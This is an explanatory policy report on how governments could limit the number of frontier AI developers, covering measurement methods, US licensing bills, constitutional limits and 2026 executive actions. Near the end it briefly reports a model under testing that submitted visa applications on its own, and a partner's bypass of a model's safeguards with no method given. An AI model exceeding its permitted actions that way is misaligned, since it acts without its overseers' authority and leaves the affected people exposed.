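# Policies for limiting or reducing the number of frontier AI developers

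## Who the frontier AI developers are and how their number could be cut

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. Examples include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). A single frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so few organisations try to build one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten firms. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts only four substantive providers of closed models.

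Governments could keep the field that small, or shrink it, with tools they already use in other industries: licences, permits, export controls, mergers, subsidies and liability law. Few AI policies set a target number of developers. Legislators who vote for a safety licence mostly want safer models, and any effect on the number of companies is a by-product. Judging that effect requires knowing who counts as a frontier developer, which varies considerably with the measure used.

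### Training compute

A model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which computers adjust during training until the model's output fits its training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick among AI chips, has a listed peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At that speed, one H100 would need about 1,600 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A hundred thousand of them would need about six days, and longer in practice, since no training run keeps its chips at their peak.

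Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, keeps a list of models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The list runs to mid-2025 and includes 33 models from 12 organisations: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, the American start-up Inflection, France's Mistral, the Saudi oil company Aramco, and China's ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Only two models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch labels the estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. OpenAI and Google have no models with estimates that high, quite possibly because they disclose too little. Epoch could give no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When developers publish too little, Epoch often estimates training compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

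This measure doesn't give a firm list of developers for December 2026. Epoch's data on the training compute of closed models is sparser after early 2025. Epoch projects around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, but several of them may come from one company.

Training compute has also become a weaker guide to capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding although its training almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Such models improve when they use more computation on each answer, which a training total leaves out. The total is also hard to define. It is unclear whether it should include work lost when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, or the computation used to generate artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid these problems by defining frontier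 developers by their spending. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" has spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

### Computing capacity

Capacity means the chips a developer can use at a given moment, whether for research, training or answering users' requests. The best public estimates by company come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch expresses each company's chips as an equivalent number of H100s, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

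| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The quality of the evidence differs from row to row. OpenAI disclosed that it ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power, and Epoch AI converts that into chips by assuming that OpenAI's fleet has the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud bills is similar, at 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure relies on a memo that OpenAI, a rival, wrote for its own investors. The memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending for the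 year was only about 42% of OpenAI's. The figures for Google and Meta are uncertain because each parent company owns an enormous fleet and outsiders do not know how much of it the AI lab gets. DeepMind's interval is so wide that the lab may have had more computing power than OpenAI or less than Anthropic.

There are five rows partly because Epoch AI chose to cover only American companies in the first version. Its *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that Epoch's researchers know that industry better, and that a lab with fewer chips that competes on capability, such as the leading Chinese ones, could in principle also be a frontier developer. Epoch believes that these five had the most capacity in the world, though it knows little about how much Microsoft and Amazon use for their own models.

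The table is also a year old, and the order of the five may well be different in December 2026. Capacity changes hands fast. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with a reported $6.8 billion for cloud computing in all of 2025.

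Together the five probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. The rest served advertising systems, cloud customers, smaller labs and others, so a newcomer with enough money could try to rent chips. That may change, and the field could narrow a great deal without any policy. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of world capacity, quadruple their own every year while the world total triples, and hold about 80% within five years.

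### Benchmark rank

The remaining measure is performance. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines the results of several tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. In early June 2026, two labs had a model that scored above 50. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that six labs did by 17 July: Anthropic (60), OpenAI (59), the Chinese lab Moonshot AI (57), SpaceXAI (54), and Z.ai and Meta (51 each).

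In early September Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among labs, and Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) put its best model in tenth place. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*, written before the Gemini 4 models appeared, declared DeepMind "no longer a frontier lab" and put its odds of regaining the lead at zero. On 28 October Google took first place in Artificial Analysis' index (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). A government that had licensed only the top six labs in early September would have excluded a company with perhaps the second-largest computing capacity in the field, less than eight weeks before it took the lead.

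A cut-off set at a fixed score would be no more stable, because Artificial Analysis revises its tests from time to time. Gemini 4 Carbon led the October version with 59 points, which would have tied for second in July.

By late November the top three models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). How many other developers count as frontier developers depends on how far behind these three they are allowed to be. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days for open-weight models, which *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines as models whose trained weights anyone may download and run. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American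 one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka compared only publicly released models, so the gap to the leading labs' unreleased models may be larger.

With a three-month allowance, the field therefore has at least four companies. A six-month allowance adds Amazon and probably Meta, SpaceXAI and Z.ai, for a total of about eight. The last three all outranked Google in September. Artificial Analysis found in October that Mistral had the strongest model from outside the United States and China.

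Open weights spread capability without changing the number of frontier developers. A company that downloads Kimi can run and alter it without having trained anything, but the download does not let the company repeat the training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

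### Whether fewer would be better

People who want fewer developers argue mainly that racing is dangerous and that a smaller field is easier to oversee. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that compete to build a powerful AI first and can gain speed by skimping on safety. In the model, extra teams can raise the danger, especially where risk-taking matters more than skill. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulators' time and technical competence will stay scarce and should go to the few companies at the frontier. That could be a reason to want fewer companies, but they do not draw that conclusion. They list easing regulatory pressure toward market concentration as an advantage of their high spending threshold. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long campaigned for open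 software, takes the other side. Krikorian likens the present to the time when one company tried to control the way into the web, and looks to open models to prevent a repeat. Prices also provide some evidence in favour of competition. After four labs released models within eight days in July, Artificial Analysis found that near-frontier performance had become two to three times cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came within a point of Anthropic's leading model at $1.04 a task against $2.75. However, the competition that lowered prices is also what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman feared.

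### How a policy changes the number

Next year's number of developers is this year's number, plus entrants, minus exits, minus the companies that vanish into another frontier developer:

$$N_{t+1} = N_t + E_t - X_t - M_t$$

A company can leave the frontier without going bankrupt if it keeps selling models but falls too far behind. A merger lowers the number of frontier developers only if both companies were frontier developers, so SpaceX's absorption of xAI did not change the number. Artificial Analysis counted two frontier developers in June and six in July, with four entrants and no exits or mergers.

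The most direct policy is a numerical cap, which fixes how many organisations may hold a licence, much as governments auction a set number of radio licences. A cap at or above the present number only limits growth. If the cap is lower, officials must also decide which organisations leave. Under a conditional entry standard, regulators instead admit every organisation that meets the stated requirements, as they do in nuclear power and banking, and nobody chooses the resulting number. A demanding standard reduces entry, and it may push out some existing developers if it also applies to them.

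Governments can get a similar result without refusing anyone, by raising costs. If developers must carry expensive insurance or face heavy liability, some will decide that frontier development is not worth the money, probably the smaller ones first. Governments can also reduce the number directly by ordering companies to merge, at the extreme combining every lab into a single national project. Selective funding can raise or lower the number, because a subsidy may create a new developer but can also cause unsubsidized rivals to lose staff and customers and drop out. Limits on where training may happen, such as export controls on chips, reduce entry in some countries but not others.

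The effect of all of these approaches depends on how many developers enter the field and how many leave it. A complete ban on new entrants won't shrink a field of eight developers until one of them fails or merges with another. And if a government merges two labs in a year when two start-ups reach the frontier, the total still rises by one.

### One country or the whole world

A national licence applies only to companies within that country's jurisdiction. If the United States cut its frontier developers from six to three, the world total would fall by three at most, and by less if a lab moved its training abroad or a foreign lab took on the excluded labs' customers and staff. Moonshot and Z.ai would continue as before, and Americans could still download their models unless another law prohibited it. Chip export controls affect foreign developers but don't reduce the number at home.

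This matters especially for the racing argument, because a domestic limit can reduce competition among American labs but not their competition with a Chinese lab whose best public model is about three months behind. A worldwide limit would need an agreement between governments, but perhaps only a few, because the seven labs at the top of Artificial Analysis' ranking in September were all American or Chinese.

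## Bills and proposals to license frontier AI developers

A licence is government permission that a company must hold before it may train or release certain models. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) identifies three points at which a government could require one: when someone assembles a large cluster of chips, when a developer trains a model on it, and when the developer puts the model into use. For example, Microsoft might need a licence for a data centre, while OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it.

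Whether a developer needs a licence to train a model or only to release it affects the number of developers. If regulators refuse to let a company release a model, the company still has its staff, its chips and the model itself, and can fix the problem and apply again. A company that cannot get permission to train will fall behind the frontier as its rivals bring out new models. None of the American proposals described here caps the number of developers. Those that require licences set conditions that a developer must meet to enter.

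### Early proposals, 2023 and 2024

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency would set safety standards and could revoke the licences of companies that broke them. Altman preferred to base the licensing threshold on a model's capabilities, with training compute as an easier substitute. He also wanted independent audits. He did not specify when the agency should refuse a first application.

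The subcommittee's leaders, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a short framework that September. It covered companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. These companies would register with an independent oversight body, which could audit applicants. To hold a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The framework included no compute threshold, grounds for refusing a licence or procedure for revoking one, though a company that let its programmes lapse would presumably lose its licence. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their current AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

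The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, went further in April 2024 with a full model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It sorted AI systems into tiers of concern and would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration to issue permits for the upper tiers. Developers of narrow systems, such as weather forecasting models, could use a fast-track form to skip the permit process. Officials would refuse other applicants mainly for failing to show that their safeguards were adequate. The bill also included emergency powers to halt dangerous work.

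### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across the board. Its licensing plan, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would turn the government's AI Safety Institute, set up in 2023, into an independent agency called the US AI Security Institute. The President would nominate its commissioners from both parties, and fees from the regulated companies could pay for it. The agency would issue three kinds of licence:

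| Licence | Who needs it | Trigger | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres | More than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Hardware tracking and checks on customers' identity |
| Training | Developers | A model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Detailed plans for managing risk, including shutdown procedures |
| Application | Anyone building an application on a licensed model | Use of the model | Declared purposes and sectors; automatic approval for applications similar to licensed ones |

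A developer first needs chips in a licensed data centre. The threshold for requiring a data centre licence, 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, is very low. About fifty H100s reach it at their peak 8-bit speed, and they would need more than three years at full speed to perform 10²⁵ operations. The licence would therefore cover university clusters and small cloud companies that could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time. This requirement probably wouldn't make the leading labs drop out, since they own their chips or rent them from large companies that can afford compliance staff. But a start-up that rents from a small provider might lose its supplier.

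The next requirement is an application to train. Seven of the twelve organisations on Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP are American, and they range in size from Google to the start-up Inflection. Writing a risk plan costs little compared with a billion-dollar research budget, but waiting for a decision may cost more, and ControlAI sets no deadline for one. A large lab can use its chips to serve customers while it waits. A start-up that has put most of its investors' money into one training run cannot, so a company like Inflection is more likely to drop out than Google. Fees could add to this effect if the agency charged every developer the same amount, because each departure would then raise the fee for the rest.

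The agency would also enforce prohibitions that apply even below the compute thresholds. Developers could not build AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, or AI that improves or develops other AI systems. They would also need a robust safety case, a structured argument that a system will stay under control. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". A regulator who applied the first prohibition literally might therefore have to refuse licenses to the leading labs while granting them to weaker ones.

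Even so, the number of frontier developers might rise. If the law holds the leaders at a fixed ceiling, slower companies can catch up.

Businesses that build on a licensed model need application licences, a burden that falls mainly on the developers' customers. But modified models must also stay within the safety rules, which is hard to reconcile with open weights because users can alter them without telling the developer. Amazon might have to stop publishing the weights of models such as Ergo to keep its licence.

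As a last step, an AI Security Board of experts could order developers to shut down dangerous models or applications. ControlAI does not specify grounds for refusing or revoking a company's licence, or describe any hearing or appeal. These gaps matter a great deal for the number of frontier developers, because a company that loses its training licence leaves the field, while one that has to shut down a model can still train another.

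### The bills of 2026

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is the most detailed of the 2026 bills. It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heavier duties depend on the developer's revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion, and a "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

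Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year. They must also register, which is the part of the bill that most resembles a licence, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. But the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the bill gives officials no power to reject it because a model is unsafe. The specific fine for not registering is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is about 1% of what the smallest large developer spends on AI in an average year.

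The bill would have the Commerce Department license auditors rather than developers. Every very large developer would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to report on the developer's safeguards at least every six months. The department could refuse a licence to an organisation that is not independent of the AI industry, and revoke the licence of one whose plan was misleading or whose methods had become obsolete. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this arrangement to fixing technical standards in law, because practice can change along with the models.

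A shortage of verifiers could still hinder developers. Once Commerce has licensed one verifier with room for a client, every very large developer has a year to hire a verifier, and a company that grows into the category after that has 90 days. Failing to hire one can bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Congress's auditors would report every year on barriers to entry for verifiers, but the bill does not require a similar report for developers.

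The bill's closest equivalent to revocation is an emergency order, which the commerce secretary could use to suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk by harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed if the secretary makes a new finding. A developer could be unable to work on its best model for 135 days before the secretary had to justify the order again. Google rose to first place in less than eight weeks in the autumn, so a company halted for that long could lose its place at the frontier, even though it could still train other models.

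The act would also make state licensing much harder, because states could not try to limit catastrophic risk by requiring developers to get approval before training or releasing a model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026) names existing safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the target of this clause. Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders. This restriction is relevant to the executive branch's role in model releases in 2026.

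The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no further action as of early September. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, was then seeking a September committee vote and new language on containing models. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

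In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated a different bill. Nobody had published a text by mid-September, so accounts of its terms rely on aides and a lobbyist who spoke to Reuters. Under the terms summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof of reasonable precautions.

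This power of veto resembles a licence, except that under the Senate draft, as reported, a developer could go ahead unless the government objected, rather than having to wait for approval. Since the veto applies to releases, a blocked company could presumably keep training. The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the November election.

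Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, launched on 23 September, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Unlike a licence, the ban would not distinguish between developers, because no company could qualify for an exemption by being careful. Like ControlAI's capability ceiling, it might leave more companies level with one another, provided the department could tell where superintelligence begins.

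Amodei, who opposes a general pause, published an outline for legislation in November. It has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would amount to a permit system if developers needed clearance before each large run, but it would be closer to the Senate's veto if officials could step in only when they saw a danger.

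The waiting period would probably slow the leader most, because the leader has the strongest model to use. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, is only about three months behind, and an American law would not make it wait. The leader could continue other research during the wait, so Moonshot would close only part of the gap.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan's 2025 proposal for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, would regulate companies rather than individual models. A company that spends enough on AI research would take on duties for its conduct as a whole, including how it protects its model weights and uses unreleased models internally. Model-based rules instead impose duties when a particular model crosses a threshold. One argument for regulating companies is that serious harm can happen before there is a product to approve. Smith gives the example of a rival country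 stealing a newly trained model from a poorly secured data centre. Another argument is that developers alter their models constantly, so officials applying model-based rules would have to keep deciding whether each version counts as new.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill combines the two approaches, using training compute to determine whether a company is a frontier developer and spending to determine how much it must do. The bill's spending threshold is $1 billion over three years, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition requires $1 billion in one year. A company that spends $400 million a year would therefore have a large developer's duties under the bill but not under their definition.

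A spending trigger is fairly gentle on entrants, since a start-up can grow for years before it applies, but it would miss a company that reached the frontier cheaply. Licensing companies also makes punishment more disruptive than refusing a single model. Taking away a company's right to operate could cut off millions of users and every business that relies on its models. Officials would probably hesitate to shut down a large company this way and might be more willing to do it to a small one. But Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger does not depend on a licence and would work equally well for simple disclosure duties.

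### Drug approval as a model

Several licensing proposals borrow from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). After a drug's maker has tested it, the FDA decides whether it may be sold. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results. They doubt that simply copying the FDA's approach would suit frontier AI.

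One problem is defining the product to be approved. A drug is a fixed substance at a fixed dose, but users and other companies can retrain an AI model, connect it to new tools or combine it with other software, after which the test results may no longer apply. Advocates of licensing can reply that approval need not be final. Smith would make developers test models at intervals during training, before release and afterwards, and the FRONTIER Act requires a developer to publish a new report when it changes a model substantially.

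Carpenter and Ezell also point to what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can put meaningful probabilities on the outcomes. A drug trial measures effects that doctors know how to look for, but an evaluator of a new AI model may not know which dangerous abilities to test for. This seems the hardest of their objections to answer. Smith concedes that the science of evaluation "is very much in its infancy" and that many approved models would probably turn out to have unknown abilities. The reply is that regulators should require monitoring after release, which makes a licence useful even when the first test misses something. But a regulator that cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one may judge applicants on what it can check, such as the quality of their paperwork, which large companies are good at producing.

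A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, but a model that helps someone make a biological weapon can hurt people who never used it. Requiring a license only at release may therefore be too late, and testing a dangerous system is itself risky. These problems are more a reason to license earlier steps, as ControlAI proposes, than a reason not to license at all.

Finally, one manufacturer is largely responsible for a drug, whereas chip owners, cloud companies, developers and application builders all affect what an AI system does. ControlAI's separate licences address this, but they would also cover many companies that are far from the frontier. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, but they suggest that governments first learn from lighter rules and better tests.

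### Constitutional limits

In the United States, a licensing requirement must also comply with the First Amendment, which protects speech. Courts are especially reluctant to allow prior restraint, which requires people to get permission before they publish. Software can count as speech. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, which the government treated as an export that needed a licence. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never issued a replacement, so opponents of licensing can cite the reasoning in *Bernstein*, but it is not binding precedent.

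Defenders of licensing reply that the government would be regulating what a model does, not what it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. By that reasoning, requiring a licence to run a data centre or a very large training run looks fairly safe from a free-speech challenge. Requiring a licence to publish open weights is more vulnerable because it restricts publication itself, and a rule that depended on the opinions a model gives would be more vulnerable still.

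In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing law and required censors to act quickly, carry the burden of proof and allow prompt court review. The FRONTIER Act only partly meets these requirements. A developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the commerce secretary then has thirty days to decide and must show adequate evidence for the order. But a court generally cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, and the developer must then show that the order was arbitrary or unlawful. Constitutional challenges to the law itself can go to court immediately. If judges saw the orders as controls on dangerous conduct, they might not apply *Freedman*.

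The other main constraint is due process, the rule that government may not take away liberty or property without fair procedures, normally notice and a hearing. A vague standard can violate this rule. ControlAI's ban on AI that surpasses human intelligence "in general tasks" would need a far more exact definition for companies to know whether they were complying. The rule is more flexible in emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let the city seize poultry it believed to be rotten and hold the hearing later. The FRONTIER Act similarly lets the secretary skip advance notice only when the danger is too close to allow it, and requires a written explanation.

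These protections can favour companies that already hold a licence over those applying for one. A licence holder has a property interest in its licence, and federal law generally gives it notice and a chance to comply before an agency takes the licence away. An applicant has such an interest only if the law entitles it to a licence once it meets the stated conditions. If officials can refuse at their discretion, an applicant can have much weaker grounds to demand a hearing than an established competitor. Congress could narrow this gap by listing the grounds for refusal and setting a deadline for decisions, neither of which is in ControlAI's plan.

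## US government approval of model releases in 2026

While Congress debated licensing bills, the executive branch began deciding when the leading American labs could release new models. No statute gives it a general power to do this, and LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation. In 2026 officials relied instead on requests, voluntary agreements and one novel use of export control law.

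| Date (2026) | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 sets up a review of frontier models | Binds agencies, not companies |
| 12 June | Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding licence requirement, lifted 30 June |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to selected partners | Government request, eased by 8 July |
| Early August | Agencies reportedly finish the review framework | Voluntary, text unpublished |
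| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Voluntary |
| 3 December | White House announces deadlines under the Accord | Voluntary |

### Executive Order 14409

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. An early draft would have made developers submit models for review 90 days before release. President Trump rejected that draft on 21 May because he was concerned it "could dull America's edge on AI technology", according to The Next Web.

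*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the final text published in the Federal Register, gave security agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark to test models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help officials choose those partners.

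Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But Section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws, so the Commerce Department could turn to export law ten days later without breaching the order. Section 5 also gives companies no right they could enforce in court, so a developer that hands over its model for 30 days is not entitled to release it afterwards.

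### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, went to the general public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a government licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either version inside or outside the United States. The company had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company switched both versions off for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality. Its older models stayed available.

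Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately imposes an immediate licence requirement on one company. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

The letter's legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality, but the rule it cited covers military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Neither provision settles whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology or source code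 to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. But a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights. The Commerce Department could reply that a rival can collect enough answers to train a copy (known as distillation). The essay finds this unconvincing because the same rules exempt finished software that a skilled engineer could take apart.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the authority at least plausible, because some of the model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might be technical information that export law covers. However, the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that existing law covered it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with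 little to decide.

Rozenshtein relates the government's side as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only after Anthropic refused. Anthropic later confirmed that the report came from Amazon researchers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Every model tested could also produce the Amazon report's one demonstration of an attack.

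If those tests are right, the order kept very little capability from foreign users, since anyone who lost access to Fable could use Kimi. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues more broadly that export controls work only where there are physical goods to track. The government's best argument is that on 12 June officials could not be sure how far the bypass extended, and the model behind Fable's safeguards was the strongest hacking tool Anthropic had built. That could justify a short suspension, but it doesn't explain why the letter gave no details of the danger or why the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models.

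To regain access, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models, staff to work alongside its evaluators and significant computing power for testing.

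### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On the day of Mythos's partial return, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request. No known legal order backed the request. On 8 July, twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had given "the green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, collects these statements and treats the clearance as the point when government approval became formal practice.

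The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, around the order's 60-day deadline, but the administration declined to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent by a coalition of advocacy groups on 9 September, urged the president to release it. The secrecy affects newcomers more than established labs. The order told agencies to design the framework with AI developers, and Anthropic says it worked with the government for ten weeks as the policy took shape. But someone planning a new frontier lab cannot look up how long a review takes or what happens if officials object.

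### The White House Accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Accord on 29 September. They agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to keep those systems from hacking into others (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). They also promised internal controls and board oversight. Trump compared the document to a constitution and called it "a form of protection". Basu (2026) was more critical in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarising the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

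Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), so the report is due around the beginning of February 2027. After a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, the task force took a fairly strict first action, telling AI companies to report rogue behaviour and fix it immediately, according to Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026).

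The 3 December announcement set deadlines for the companies' commitments. By 31 December, each signatory is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

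As reported, the Accord gives the government no power to block a release, but the companies may still find it hard to abandon. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman helps lead the task force, can sue businesses that deceive the public, so a signatory that announced an audit and never held one would run some risk of a lawsuit. LawAI counts the commission's consumer protection powers among the more promising tools for overseeing AI.

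### How a request can work as a licence

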